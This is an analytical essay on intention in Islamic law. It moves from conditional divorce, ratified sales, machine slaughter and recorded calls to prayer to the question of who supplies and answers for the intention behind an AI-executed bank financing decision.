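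Hanafis have more trouble explaining it. In their theory, the words become a cause only when the condition is met, as if he had spoken at that moment, when he is insane. They answer that the law only treats him as speaking then, and that he needed legal capacity when he actually spoke, which was while he was sane. This answer is a little ad hoc, but the theory also affects rulings in other cases. If a man tells a woman he has not married, "If I marry you, you are divorced," Hanafis say that the divorce takes effect as soon as they marry. Shafi'is say the words have no effect, because she was not his wife when he said them.

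If the husband authorises a friend to divorce his wife on Friday but permanently loses his reason on Wednesday, the friend's authority ends under Hanafi law and she remains married. If the husband had instead said on Monday, "When Friday comes, you are divorced," the marriage would end on Friday despite his insanity. The outcomes differ because an agent's authority has to last until he uses it, while a condition requires nothing more from the husband.

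Jurists also disagree about what the husband must have meant. Ibn Taymiyya thought that many such men only want to stop their wives from doing something and would hate to lose them. He treated their words as an oath, so if the wife goes in, the husband owes the expiation for a broken oath and stays married. A 1929 Egyptian law adopted much of this view and gives no effect to a conditional divorce meant only as pressure. Twelver Shi'is, the largest branch of Shi'i Islam, reject conditional divorce whatever the husband intended.

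Ibn Taymiyya's view is kinder to families and probably closer to what angry husbands want. But it makes the outcome depend on what a man intended months or years earlier, and nobody can ask him if he has since lost his sanity.

### A contract made without authority

If someone sells a travelling neighbour's camel to a merchant for a good price but without the owner's authority, jurists call the seller a *fuduli*, roughly a meddler. Hanafis and Malikis treat the sale as pending until the owner returns. If he ratifies it, the sale is valid; otherwise he keeps the camel. Shafi'is and most Hanbalis say the sale was void from the start, so the owner and the merchant must make a new one if they both still want it.

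Those who allow ratification cite 'Urwa al-Bariqi, to whom Muhammad gave a gold coin to buy a sheep. 'Urwa bought two with it, sold one for a gold coin, and came back with a sheep and the money. Nobody had told him to sell anything, yet Muhammad blessed his trading. Opponents cite Muhammad's instruction to another Companion, "Do not sell what you do not have," and suggest that 'Urwa had a general authority to trade for Muhammad, though there is no mention of one in the story. The instruction may concern a man who sells goods as his own before he has obtained them, which the neighbour with the camel is not doing.

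On the Hanafi view, the owner's intention comes last, after the sale. He approves one particular sale at a known price, so he knows more about it than most principals know when they appoint an agent. His ratification then counts as prior authorization, so the merchant owns any calf the camel has borne since the sale. But the parties and the camel must still be alive when he ratifies the sale, and his silence does not count as approval.

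| Arrangement | Who intends | When | What he intends | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alms through an agent | The owner; for Shafi'is, also an agent to whom he delegates the intention | When he appoints the agent or hands over the money | To pay his alms | The owner had no intention, or the agent pays the wrong person |
| Pilgrimage by proxy | The proxy | On entering the sacred state | A pilgrimage for the absent person | The proxy intends his own; for Shafi'is and Hanbalis, he has not yet made his own |
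| Sacrifice through a slaughterer | The owner and the slaughterer | The owner at the handover or the cut; the slaughterer at the cut | The owner, a sacrifice; the slaughterer, to slaughter | The slaughterer is unfit or, except for Shafi'is, deliberately omits the invocation |
| Hunting dog | The hunter | At the release | To hunt, usually without picking out an animal | The dog sets off unsent, an unsent dog joins it or, for most Sunnis, it eats the catch |
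| Conditional divorce | The husband | When he speaks | To say the words, knowing what they mean | The marriage ends before the condition is met; for Ibn Taymiyya, he meant only a threat |
| Unauthorised contract | The owner | After the contract | To accept that contract | He refuses or the goods have perished; for Shafi'is and most Hanbalis, it was void already |

### Approving a payment of alms afterwards

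A man told his uncle that he was thinking of giving his alms to Mrs X. The uncle paid her from his own pocket and told her it was his nephew's alms. The nephew then asked whether he could approve the payment and repay his uncle. Reasat replied in *Is Paying Someone’s Zakat Without Their Instruction Valid?* that under Hanafi law the payment did not count as the nephew's alms, because he had not told his uncle to make it. Badāt confirms in *Discharging Zakāt on Behalf of Another* that the uncle could have used his own money if the nephew had asked him first.

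Hanafis let a man ratify the sale of his camel but not the payment of his alms. They explain that the uncle gave away his own money, so the gift took effect at once as the uncle's charity and left nothing pending for the nephew to approve. They reason the same way about purchases. If someone buys a horse in his own name, hoping that a friend will want it, the horse is his, and the friend can get it only by buying it from him.

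The explanation also accounts for an exception. If the uncle had been holding his nephew's money and paid Mrs X with that, the nephew could ratify the payment, but only while she still had the money. Hanafis similarly let a man who gave a poor person his own money without any intention decide afterwards that it was alms, if the poor person still has it. They also say that someone who gives away everything he owns without thinking of alms no longer owes any, because the share he owed was part of the gift.

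Once a worshipper has finished the movements of prayer, nothing like the coins in Mrs X's purse remains for a new intention to govern. Hanafis let someone who forgot to form the intention for a Ramadan fast the night before form it during the morning, but most of the fast is then still to come.

Permission can be much less explicit than Reasat requires. In *Is My Zakat Fulfilled if My Father Paid It?*, Rabbani answers a questioner whose father had mixed the questioner's earnings with his own for eight years and paid 2.5 percent of the total every Ramadan. Rabbani rules that the payments count for all eight years, and points out that the questioner knew about them. Hanafis infer permission from custom when a man makes the small end-of-Ramadan payment for his wife and the grown children in his household. Extending this to the yearly alms is a larger step, since a child may keep quiet out of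 deference and never think about alms. Rabbani also credits the questioner with coming forward unasked, but coming forward now cannot supply an intention for payments made years before. The ruling is sound only if, in at least some sense, the questioner had been leaving the money with the father so that he would pay.

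## Machine slaughter and the recorded call to prayer

Lawful slaughter requires a person who intends it and says God's name (the *tasmiya*), but with automatic blades, no person makes the cut. When poultry plants began to use them, jurists had to decide whether a worker could say the *tasmiya* when he switched on the machine, as a hunter says it when he releases the dog that does the killing. Jurists have been much less willing to accept a call to prayer played from a tape.

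### From the hook to the blade

On the usual line, as ul Haq describes it, workers hang each chicken by its legs from a hook on a moving chain. The chain carries the bird through electrified water, which stuns it, and then past a rotating blade set to cut its throat without taking off its head. An operator switches on the blade, which may then run for hours and kill hundreds of birds a minute.

The blade also misses some birds. Ul Haq says in one place that it misses almost 5 percent, and in another that it misses or wrongly cuts about 10 percent. The second figure includes birds cut in the stomach or elsewhere, which may explain part of the difference. One or two people therefore stand after the blade with knives, and they must say the invocation over each bird they cut. If a bird has already died from a cut to the stomach or in the water, its meat is unlawful even though the operator intended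 a proper slaughter, because nobody can slaughter a dead animal.

### Who slaughters the bird

When one person sets up a result (the causer, *mutasabbib*) and another brings it about (the direct doer, *mubashir*), jurists attribute the result to the direct doer. For example, if one man digs a well and another makes an animal fall into it, the second man, not the digger, has to pay for the animal.

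Ul Haq's argument makes the operator of a slaughter line the slaughterer, even though the rule seems to point to the blade, which makes the cut after the operator starts it. He notes that the machine and the electricity are lifeless. When jurists cannot attribute an act to its direct doer, they attribute it to the person who caused it. The operator must therefore be a Muslim, a Jew or a Christian, and he must intend the slaughter and say the invocation himself.

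The Pakistani jurist Taqi Usmani reached the same result with a shorter argument. In a passage that IslamQA's *How is “Bismillah” to be said when slaughtering chickens* quotes, he argued that an act cannot be attributed to a machine, because it is not sentient, so the person who uses it acts by means of it. On this view the blade is a tool, like a knife, and the operator is the direct doer. This is the better explanation, because causing an animal's death is not enough to make its meat lawful. A man who leaves a knife in a field where a sheep then falls on it has helped to cause its death but has not slaughtered it.

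A few scholars at a seminar of the Islamic Fiqh Academy of India disagreed. They held that the slaughterer on such a line is a machine, not a human being, so none of the birds is lawful. They would have to explain why a knife in a man's hand is different, and could answer that he decides on each stroke and makes it himself, whereas the operator does neither.

Shi'i jurists have discussed the same problem. Encyclopedia of Contemporary Jurisprudence's *Industrial slaughter* reports that the Iranian jurist Mahmoud Hashemi Shahroudi argued that an act belongs to a free agent as long as no one else's will comes between his own and the result, however much time passes and however complicated the tool is. Some objected that people naturally take "what you slaughter", which the Qur'an (5:3) permits, to mean slaughter by hand. He answered that a general word keeps its wider meaning even if one kind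 of case is more common.

Hashemi Shahroudi also recognized that the person who starts the machine is not always the slaughterer. If the machine is already running when workers attach the animals, the slaughterer is whoever performs the last step of attaching them, and he should say the invocation as he attaches each one. He is like a man who makes an animal fall into an open well, because the danger is already there and he puts the animal in its way. This fits a continuous line better than the usual Sunni answer does, since the operator may have started the blade before a particular bird reached the plant. But the people who hang the birds would then have to meet the conditions for a slaughterer, which a plant might find harder to arrange than one qualified operator.

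### How many birds one invocation covers

Classical Hanafi books already had rules for killing several animals together. If a man lays one goat on top of another and cuts both throats with a single stroke, one invocation covers both. If he holds several sparrows in his hand and kills them one after another, the second sparrow needs its own invocation, even if he kills it immediately after the first. Al-Haskafi, a seventeenth-century Hanafi, explained that the two killings are separate acts, so each needs an invocation.

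Most of the scholars at the Indian seminar applied this rule to the chickens and accepted only the first bird to reach the blade. They would have accepted a machine with many knives that killed a whole group of birds at once.

Ul Haq's first set of conditions follows the same reasoning. All the birds must be at the blade before the operator starts it, the operator must intend to slaughter all of them and say the invocation for them, and the machine must kill them simultaneously. The operator must repeat the procedure for each new batch. Current lines fail these conditions because the birds reach the blade one by one and new ones keep arriving for hours. Nobody had yet made a blade large enough to kill hundreds of chickens together, so ul Haq suggested building a huge wheel with a sharp edge and having the operator bring all the birds to it at once.

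His final conditions are less strict and no longer require the birds to die together. The operator may intend all the birds that the machine will kill in a set period, such as two hours without a stop, if he gathers them in one place beforehand. The rule about the sparrows would still exclude continuous slaughter, so he seems to have relaxed the condition because several fiqh academies had accepted the practice.

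Those who accept continuous slaughter count one uninterrupted run of the machine as one act. Several prominent scholars at the Indian seminar took this view, including the academy's founder, Mujahidul Islam Qasmi. The Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah, an international body of jurists, ruled in 1997 that one invocation was enough for each group of birds slaughtered in a continuous session. Saudi Arabia's Standing Committee, which issues official fatwas, agreed. All of them require a new invocation after the machine stops.

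Somebody must decide to restart the machine after a stop, so it is reasonable to ask him for a new intention and a new invocation then, even though it can look arbitrary that a power cut would turn one act into two without changing anything about the birds. The theory also explains why the Standing Committee still required a separate invocation for every bird a man kills by hand, since he makes a separate cut each time.

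Muhammad al-Ashqar, who sat on Kuwait's fatwa council, gave a practical argument instead. A man who kills 1,200 chickens an hour by hand would have to say the invocation every three seconds, and the Qur'an (22:78) says that God has not imposed hardship in religion. The council therefore allowed one invocation for a continuous session even when people kill the birds by hand. His argument is weaker for machine slaughter, because an operator who isn't cutting each bird's throat by hand has more time to say the invocation.

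The Saudi jurist Ibn 'Uthaymin (d. 2001) wanted the invocation to refer to particular birds. If workers line up a thousand chickens and the operator says the invocation as he starts the machine, it counts for those thousand, but he must say it again for the next thousand. Ibn 'Uthaymin compared him to a hunter who says God's name, shoots at a flock and brings down twenty birds. When a visitor to a poultry farm reported that a slaughterman said the invocation once on arriving and thought that was enough for five hundred thousand chickens, Ibn 'Uthaymin rejected the practice. The hunter can see the flock he is aiming at, even though he does not know which birds he will hit, whereas the slaughterman could not have seen most of the half million birds.

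Siraj Desai, a South African Hanafi, allowed much less. On Askmufti.co.za he considered a plant where men killed the chickens by hand and used a machine only for the one or two in a hundred they missed. The blade turned only while a Muslim held down a button. Desai required him to press it separately for each bird and to say the invocation exactly as he pressed, because a slaughterer must have full control of his instrument. He said ordinary machine slaughter is unlawful for the same reason.

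Egypt's official fatwa office, Dar Al-Ifta, was more permissive. In 2003 the owner of a slaughterhouse asked about birds that a machine killed "without any human intervention", apart from an operator who said the invocation once. The office allowed this in *Mechanical slaughtering*, reasoning that any tool is lawful if it cuts the veins and makes the blood flow, except a tooth or nail still attached to the body. This establishes that a rotating blade can be a lawful tool, but not that the operator is the one using it. The fatwa does not mention intention, perhaps because the office thought the operator's invocation made his intention obvious.

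Governments have had to turn these opinions into rules that an inspector can check. The United Arab Emirates replaced a 2015 Gulf regulation with its own standard, the UAE Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology's *Animal Slaughtering Requirements according to Islamic Rules* (2022), which defines lawful slaughter as including "the intention of slaughtering". An inspector cannot see an intention, so the clauses on automatic slaughter regulate what the operator does. He must be an adult Muslim, Jew or Christian, and he must say the invocation before he starts the knife for each continuous group. He may not leave while the machine is running, and if he stops it and goes out, he must repeat the invocation when he returns.

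The rule against leaving the machine is stricter than the rule for a hunter, whose dog may kill out of his sight. If only the operator's intention at the start mattered, he could start the machine and leave. The rule makes more sense if he is still slaughtering while the machine runs, or if he has to be there to stop it when something goes wrong. The standard also forbids labels that suggest hand slaughter on meat from an automatic line, so a buyer who follows a stricter jurist can avoid that meat.

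### Borrowing the hunter's rule

Usmani objected to letting one invocation cover a whole run because he held that it should refer to a particular animal and come just before the cut. On an automatic line, the operator has no particular bird in mind, and the machine may still be killing a day or two after the operator says the invocation.

The rules on hunting offered a way around both objections, since one invocation covers whatever the dog catches after its release. Usmani acknowledged that jurists relaxed the rules for the hunter out of necessity, because he cannot get hold of a wild animal, and that a slaughterhouse faces no such necessity. But the population had grown and there were too few slaughtermen, so he suggested that the need for meat might justify a similar concession. He put this forward for other scholars to discuss, saying he was not certain of it and had not issued a fatwa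 based on it.

IslamQA is more confident and argues that one invocation is enough for the whole run, because the operator's invocation attaches to the machine as a hunter's does to his weapon.

Usmani's experience counts against the analogy. He persuaded a large slaughterhouse on the island of Réunion to remove the rotating knife and have four Muslim men take turns cutting the throats, each saying the invocation as he cut. Production did not fall. If four men can keep up with the blade, the demand for chicken is not a good reason to relax the rule. A plant with a much faster line might have a better case, but it could also hire more men. The hunter has no comparable alternative, because he cannot restrain a wild animal before he kills it.

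### An invocation that the slaughterer does not say

Some plants tried to meet the requirement by having other people say the words. A British slaughterhouse employed five men to repeat the invocation beside a machine that someone else operated. Usmani saw one man doing the same job in Canada and argued that his words had no effect because he was not the slaughterer, could not keep pace with the birds, and might miss dozens whenever something distracted him. IslamQA calls the practice a waste of time. A farm at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia instead moved its quail past a wall with the invocation written on it, which Ibn 'Uthaymin dismissed as ignorance.

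Shi'i jurists disagree about whether a taped invocation is valid. According to the Encyclopedia of Contemporary Jurisprudence, Ali Khamenei and Ali al-Sistani reject it. The argument for their position is that the slaughterer must say the words himself, pay attention to them and mean them. The Lebanese jurist Muhammad Hussein Fadlallah (d. 2010) thought that a slaughterer who switches on a tape, intending it as his invocation, has said God's name over the animal, though he advised caution. On this view, the tape player is only the slaughterer's tool, and if a man used one to broadcast a false accusation of unchastity, people would rightly say that he had slandered his victim.

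The comparison with slander shows that people can act through recorded words. But slander, live or recorded, harms the victim's reputation as soon as other people hear it, whereas an invocation does not work by informing anyone. If the invocation is meant to make the slaughterer acknowledge God as he takes a life, there is good reason to require him to say it himself. The UAE standard forbids both recordings and inscriptions.

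### The recorded call to prayer

A muezzin gives the call to prayer (*adhan*) five times a day to let Muslims know that it is time to pray. A recording can do that just as well. But the call is also an act of worship, and in 1986 the Islamic Fiqh Council of the Muslim World League, in Mecca, ruled that mosques could not play a recording in place of a muezzin.

Several fatwas give the lack of intention as a reason that a recorded call to prayer is invalid. IslamWeb's *Calling Athaan with a cassette tape* (2008) reports the council's argument that a call from an insane or drunk man is invalid because he does not intend it, and that the same is true of a tape. Khalid al-Muslih, in *From the rulings of the recorded Adhan* (2007), cites the hadith on intentions. He adds that a recording is only a report of what somebody said earlier, so nobody is making the call now.

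But this is rarely the only reason given. The Mufti of Federal Territory's *AlKafi 1373* lists it along with several others. The call is a public emblem of Islam, and Muslims have made it in person since the first year after the migration to Medina. Muhammad told his followers that "one of you should pronounce" it, which the Egyptian scholar 'Atiyya Saqr took to mean a living person who is present at the time. The call is also bodily worship, so one man may not finish a call that another began.

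Other jurists reject the recorded call without mentioning intention. The Saudi Standing Committee, in fatwas reproduced in IslamQA's *Is It Permissible to Give Recorded Adhan from Radio?*, relies on the Prophet's command and on the duty of each community to appoint someone who can make the call. *Fiqh of Contemporary Issues in Worship*, an Arabic work, argues that people may worship God only in ways that revelation has laid down, and that revelation did not prescribe playing a recording. A ruling on Fatwa-Online says that whoever makes the call must be a responsible Muslim, which rules out a recording.

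IslamQA also objects to mosques that broadcast a live call from one place instead of having their own muezzins. The man at the microphone intends the call and makes it at the right time, so the objection cannot be about missing intention and must be that each mosque should have its own call. The council likewise feared that mosques would stop appointing muezzins if they could use tapes.

Suppose a muezzin records his own voice and starts the tape himself at dawn, intending to call people to prayer. If a slaughterman's intention can make a machine's cut his own, the muezzin's intention might seem to make the recorded call his. The comparison with a drunk man would then fail, because it treats the tape player as the caller, whereas most of these jurists do not treat the blade as the slaughterer. The ban would still stand on the other grounds. The law requires the slaughterman to bring about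 a result, a cut throat, and lets him use a tool, but it requires the muezzin to perform an act of worship with his own voice, which he does not do by starting a tape.

This also explains why al-Muslih allows recordings in hospitals and offices where they do not replace the muezzin. Used this way, a recording only signals the time for prayer, like an alarm clock, and needs no intention. Someone who hears a proper call should repeat its words. If he repeats a recorded one, al-Muslih says, God will reward him for the words but not for answering a call.

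One of al-Muslih's arguments would not apply to a synthetic voice, because such a voice need not repeat anything a person once said. But it would still not meet the requirement that a responsible Muslim make the call.

### Recitation from a parrot or an echo

Hanafi jurists discussed voices without a speaker long before tape recorders existed. Anyone who hears certain verses of the Qur'an must prostrate, but Hanafis usually hold that this does not apply to someone who hears such a verse from a parrot or as an echo. Al-Kasani (d. 1191) reasoned that neither sound is a recitation, because a valid recitation needs a reciter who can understand what he is doing. He gave the same reason for excusing someone who hears the verse from an insane man.

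Hanafis require a listener to prostrate when a non-Muslim recites a verse of prostration, even though a non-Muslim cannot normally form a valid intention for Muslim worship. The reciter therefore needs discernment but need not recite for the sake of God.

This rule does not fit recordings well. A jurist who follows al-Kasani can easily excuse the listener because a recording, like an echo, repeats an earlier sound. But the original reciter understood what he was reading, as does a man whose voice echoes off a cliff. Al-Kasani's reason therefore explains the parrot better than the echo. Al-Muslih's point that nobody is speaking the words now is more useful for the echo and the recording.

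### A line that restarts itself

The blade on an ordinary slaughter line moves in the same way whether the next bird is large, small or missing. Jurists can therefore attribute the cut to a person without considering whether the machine had an intention. Some of their reasons apply better than others to a machine that makes decisions.

Usmani's reason was that machines are not sentient. If the same holds for software, the person who uses it remains the doer, no matter how much the software decides. Hashemi Shahroudi's condition, that no other will may intervene, is harder to apply. If pursuing a goal is enough to count as a will, some software may have one, and its choice could then mean that the operator is not the slaughterer. If the condition refers only to a will that the law recognises, software has none and the operator is still the slaughterer. Hashemi Shahroudi was writing about slaughter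 machines in the 1990s and did not need to choose between these meanings.

Suppose a plant installs software that examines each chicken with a camera, adjusts the blade to fit the bird's neck, removes sick birds from the chain and restarts the line after a jam. Adjusting the blade should cause little difficulty, because the operator meant to cut the birds' throats and the software makes a bad cut less likely. Even Ibn 'Uthaymin should have no objection to removing sick birds if the operator had the whole batch in front of him when he said God's name, because the software adds no birds to that batch.

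The jurists who accept one invocation for a continuous run all require another after a stop. If the software clears a jam at night and restarts the blade while the operator is asleep, nobody has said the invocation for the new run. Saying it in the evening for every restart before morning would not meet these jurists' requirement. A husband can pronounce a divorce that takes effect only when a condition is met, but a slaughterer must say the invocation at the time of slaughter, and these jurists let it last only while the machine keeps running. Shafi'is do not require the invocation for the meat to be lawful, but they would still have to determine who slaughtered the birds. The plant could avoid the dispute by programming the software to wait until the operator says the invocation and presses the button.

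## Whether a human must supply and own the intention behind an AI-executed decision

Suppose an Islamic bank uses an AI system to decide financing requests. A baker wants a delivery van. Because the bank may not charge interest on a loan, it would buy the van for 10,000 dollars and sell it to her for 11,000, payable over two years. The system checks her records and either concludes the sale or turns her down. It handles 10,000 requests a day, and no employee approves them one by one.

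The argument that a person must stand behind each of these choices has three steps:

1. A moral act needs an intention.
2. An AI system has no intention.
3. So a human must supply the intention behind each decision the system carries out, or that decision is not a moral act.

The first step holds for reward, and for acts such as worship and lying that depend on what the doer means. If the bank also passed on its customers' alms, the payments would count as alms only if the customers intended them. The step fails for duties such as repaying a debt, and for harm, since a sleeper can smother an infant without intending anything.

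Financing falls between these cases. Selling the baker a van requires the bank's consent, so somebody must have meant to sell. Turning her down requires no such intention, since she ends up without a van whether a manager refused her, the system crashed or her form was lost. But a refusal can still wrong her, for instance if the system scores applicants lower for being women.

Whether the second step is true depends on what "intention" means. If it means pursuing a goal, the step is probably false. If it means niyya, the step is true, but then the first step is false of most of what a bank does, because selling a van doesn't require thinking of God. The argument works best for contracts if "intention" means a legally recognised will, since a sale needs one and the system has none.

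Even then, the conclusion allows the bank to say that nobody supplied an intention, so the decision was not a moral act and the baker has nobody to complain to. Anyone who finds this unacceptable needs a further premise, that people may not set decisions in motion without someone to answer for them. That premise is very plausible, but it requires only that someone answer for the decision, not that anyone intended it.

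Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues (2026), in *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption*, argue for something close to this premise. In their view, AI has no legal capacity, so people or institutions remain responsible for the transactions it carries out. They prefer to call an AI system a tool rather than compare it to a child who trades under a guardian, because a child is a human being who will grow into full responsibility. They attribute the system's acts to whoever designs, owns or uses it, but that could be a software company, a bank or a bank officer. They also quote a rule of Malaysia's central bank that lets a legal entity be a party to a sale, so a contract can bind a bank even though a bank cannot form an intention in the heart.

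AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, say that a fatwa needs more behind it than an institution that can pay. A scholar forms an intention, can explain how he reached a ruling, and is personally liable for it before God and the community. None of this is true of a language model, so they would not let one rule on anybody's personal circumstances. They say a ruling would need "accountable authorship" even if scholars and models learned in similar ways.

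They would let a model pass on settled rulings, which even a child can do by reading from a book. A bank could make a similar distinction. A system that tells the baker she earns less than the published minimum passes on a decision the managers have already made. If it instead scores her by comparing her bank statements with those of thousands of other traders, nobody has made the decision beforehand. The comparison with fatwas is limited, because a bank that refuses financing does not claim to tell the baker what God requires of her.

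The bank could try to supply an intention at several points. An officer could approve each decision, or form one intention when he starts the system. The bank could rely on a policy that its directors adopted long before, or it could ratify the decisions afterwards.

### Approving each decision

Religious teachers in Singapore have suggested something like the first of these for people who put religious questions to ChatGPT. *AI, Authority, and Intention in Religious Decision Making* (McGrail 2024), an anthropologist's report of his interviews there, describes the worry that prompted the suggestion. One person told him that a chatbot is unlike a radio, because someone who hears the call to prayer on the radio knows that the person at the other end has the right intention. This person thought ChatGPT could never have an Islamic intention, because it draws on everything from books to Reddit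 and did not name its sources. Its unnamed mix of sources is a better reason to doubt its answers than to deny it an intention, since a well-read person may also forget where he learned something.

The study also surveyed fifty Singaporean Muslims. Several (McGrail does not give the number) said that a humanlike AI could not convert to Islam, partly because it would have no soul and no genuine convictions.

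The teachers' practical solution was for the user to treat the chatbot's reply as a starting point and check it against traditional sources. McGrail writes that "the locus of intention returns to the user" in this case, so nobody has to worry about ChatGPT's intention. This works because a chatbot's reply changes nothing until somebody acts on it. The bank's system acts by itself, so the bank would have to create a similar pause by making an officer approve each decision before it takes effect, and the decision would then no longer be AI-executed, strictly speaking.

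At five seconds each, 10,000 approvals take almost 14 hours, so two officers could finish them in a working day. But five seconds is only long enough to read the baker's name and the system's recommendation, not to find out that her income fell last year because she was ill. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the bank needs more than two hundred officers to finish in a day, and the system may not save enough work to justify buying it.

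McGrail expects this kind of pressure. He cites research on people who taught others to slow down and check what they read online, and who were expected to teach more students in less time.

A sale that a bank officer approves in five seconds is still valid, because he knows that pressing the button commits the bank. His reward from God is less certain. If he starts the day intending to treat people fairly for God's sake, that intention may last while his attention wanders, as it can in prayer, but he can hardly earn a reward for weighing requests that he never weighed. He deserves blame for mistakes he could have noticed in the time he had, and whoever gave him only five seconds deserves blame for many of the others.

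### An intention when the system starts

The officer could instead form a single intention each morning, to finance the applicants who meet the bank's requirements that day. He can intend to sell vans to people he has never heard of, just as a hunter can release his dog without choosing a particular animal.

A sale is in one respect easier to authorize in advance than machine slaughter, which requires a new invocation after a stop. The seller only has to consent, and he can do that before the sale, as the owner of a vending machine does. If the bank's system crashes at noon and restarts itself, the officer's morning consent probably still covers the afternoon's sales.

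But a hunter may rely only on a trained dog, and the bank needs similar evidence that its system is reliable. It could run the system on old requests, compare the results with what happened to those customers, and repeat the test whenever it changes the software. If the officer starts a system that nobody has tested, he and his managers deserve blame for what it does, even if they meant well.

Any reward would be for the officer's resolve and the care he took. He cannot claim to have been kind to the baker in particular, because he did not know she had applied.

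### A standing policy

The directors could also adopt a policy in January, for example to sell to any applicant whose instalments would take less than a quarter of her income, and let the system apply it until they change it. Saparwadi and colleagues offer a Hanafi defence of contracts that AI systems conclude in this way. Hanafis count only one essential element in a contract, the expression of offer and acceptance, and treat the parties and the goods as conditions. People can then use the program's code to express an agreement they have already made, and the system merely carries it out. Most other jurists count the parties as essential too. Saparwadi and colleagues think these jurists would find such a contract harder to accept, because the AI system that concludes it cannot be a party.

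One of their examples is Fizzy, an insurance scheme that paid passengers automatically if their flight was at least two hours late. The Hanafi defence suits Fizzy well. The insurer and the passenger had already agreed on the two-hour threshold, so they had nothing left to decide when the plane landed, just as a husband has nothing left to decide once he has pronounced a conditional divorce. The same is true of the January policy on instalments.

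The defence is weaker for a system that learns. If the directors' policy is only to finance people who are likely to repay, and the system works out for itself what makes repayment likely, nobody has expressed the rule that it applies to the baker. Saparwadi and colleagues themselves describe systems that predict market movements and renegotiate contract terms, and it is hard to see how such systems only carry out intentions that people completed beforehand. The Shafi'i jurists who let a small child deliver alms to a named person, but not choose the recipient, would probably accept the policy on instalments and object to the one on likely repayment.

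In *Conscience after Code*, Rehman and Khalid (2026) want developers, institutions and regulators to state the moral purpose of an AI system in advance. This would be useful because a bank that writes down that its system exists to help small traders will find it harder to explain why the system refuses most of them. But such a statement gives only the bank's reason for offering financing, not whom it means to finance or on what terms, so it cannot supply the consent to a particular sale.

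Directors who adopt a fair policy for God's sake may be rewarded for it, but they must also keep paying attention to it. If complaints later show that the system turns away everyone who was ill the previous year, and the directors do nothing, they are like a man who watches his animal eat a neighbour's crops and does not stop it.

### Ratification afterwards

Finally, the bank could let the system act and have its officers ratify the sales each evening. Hanafi law lets an owner ratify an unauthorised sale. This option might seem ideal to a bank that follows Hanafi law, because the officers can see exactly what the system has sold and at what price before they ratify.

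However, the unauthorised seller in the classical cases was a person who could make a contract. Zulkepli and colleagues explain that a child with discernment may make some transactions with his guardian's approval, but a child without discernment cannot make any valid transaction. If an AI system also lacks discernment, it made no contract during the day, and the officers have nothing to ratify. Their approval would be the bank's first valid consent, and the sale would date from the evening. The date makes little difference for a van, but if the system sold a farmer a cow at noon and it calved at three, the calf would belong to the farmer if the officers had ratified the noon sale, and to the bank if they had made a new one.

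Saparwadi and colleagues suggest that a well-programmed system has a "functional" discernment, because it can check whether the conditions of a contract are met and reject wrong input. A jurist might use this idea to argue that the system's sales are pending until the bank ratifies them. Saparwadi and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, and they say that functional discernment is not equivalent to reason. The conclusion would be a large step, since simple machines such as coin-operated turnstiles also reject wrong input.

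Ratification does little for people the system has refused. Officers who review the day's sales will not see the baker's name, and by the time anyone looks at her case she may have bought a van elsewhere. The officers also cannot turn the system's earlier choices into their own good deeds, though they may earn a reward for checking honestly and correcting mistakes. If they see that a sale is unfair and ratify it anyway, they share the blame.

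| Source of the intention | Is the sale valid? | Who may earn reward, and for what? | Who deserves blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | Yes, even after a hasty look | The officer, for the care he takes | The officer, for what he could have noticed, and whoever set his pace |
| Intention when the system starts | Yes, if it makes the kind of sale the officer meant | The officer, for his resolve and care | Those who start a system they have reason to distrust |
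| Standing policy | Yes, if the policy settles the terms; doubtful if the system works them out | The directors, for adopting a fair policy | The directors, for a careless policy or for keeping one that does harm |
| Ratification afterwards | Only from the evening, unless jurists treat the system's sale as pending | The officers, for honest checking | Those who knowingly ratify an unfair sale, and those who let the system act unchecked |

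The table has no column for liability because liability barely changes with the method the bank uses. If the system takes a payment from the wrong customer's account, the bank must return the money in every case, since a person must compensate for a loss he causes directly, even unintentionally. The baker has a weaker claim because the Majalla's rules on compensation mostly concern property that someone has taken or damaged, and she has lost nothing she owned. The bank may therefore deserve blame for an unfair refusal without owing her any money.

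### Unforeseen decisions and empty approvals

One objection to relying on an earlier intention is that people cannot intend what they cannot foresee. Saparwadi and colleagues ask whether a person's consent still counts when a system acts in ways that person did not predict. They call the resulting uncertainty algorithmic *gharar*, after the excessive uncertainty that Islamic law forbids in contracts. The bank can reply that its officer foresaw the kind of decision, though not each instance. This is a good reply in cases such as the system selling a van to a baker the officer has never met.

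The reply fails when the system makes a kind of decision that nobody expected. Zulkepli and colleagues cite research finding that rural entrepreneurs faced persistent bias in automated lending. They also cite a warning that scoring people by their phone data could penalise small factories owned by women, because these leave few digital records. A manager who meant to finance sound businesses did not intend to refuse women for lack of data, but he could have learned of that risk from the warning.

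AbuTaleb and colleagues compare the developers of AI to doctors, who in Islamic tradition were liable for foreseeable harm. By this standard, the manager is responsible for refusals that he did not intend but should have foreseen. If no careful person could have foreseen the harm, the manager deserves no blame, though the bank may still have to pay for any damage.

Bias can also affect the validity of a sale even when the bank clearly consented to it. Suppose the system approves the baker but charges her 12,000 dollars instead of 11,000 because of the district she lives in. Zulkepli and colleagues argue that discriminatory pricing may make a contract defective or even void. A director's personal signature would not have removed that problem, so supplying an intention does not always make a decision valid.

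Having a human approve each decision faces a different objection, that clicking to approve does not amount to forming an intention. Rehman and Khalid write that an officer who merely ratifies a machine's recommendation does not solve the ethical problem, because "Presence is not the same as responsibility." They want the officer to use his own judgement and be free to refuse a decision that is efficient but wrong.

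There is a good reply to this objection as it applies to the sale itself. An officer who deliberately clicks "approve" without reading the file has still sold the van, just as a husband who pronounces a divorce as a joke has still divorced his wife. But reward and moral judgement depend on more than the click, so the objection succeeds on those points. The bank could at least find out how bad the problem is by mixing some plainly wrong recommendations in with the real ones and seeing whether the officers stop them. It should also check what happens to the careers of officers who refuse too often.

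### Shared work and exceeded authority

Engineers write the bank's software, another company supplies the data, the directors set the aim and an officer starts the system. So it may be hard to say whose intention lies behind the bank's decision to refuse the baker.

Saparwadi and colleagues propose two ways to share the cost when such a system causes a loss. Each contributor could guarantee (*kafala*) its own part, so that the developer answers for the code, the data supplier for the data and the user for what he enters. If nobody can trace the cause, a common fund (*takaful*) would pay the victim. The contributors would pay into it beforehand, in proportion to their risk and benefit. The guarantees give each of them a reason to be careful, but the fund could discourage them from keeping records that would reveal the cause of a loss, because it pays when the cause is unclear.

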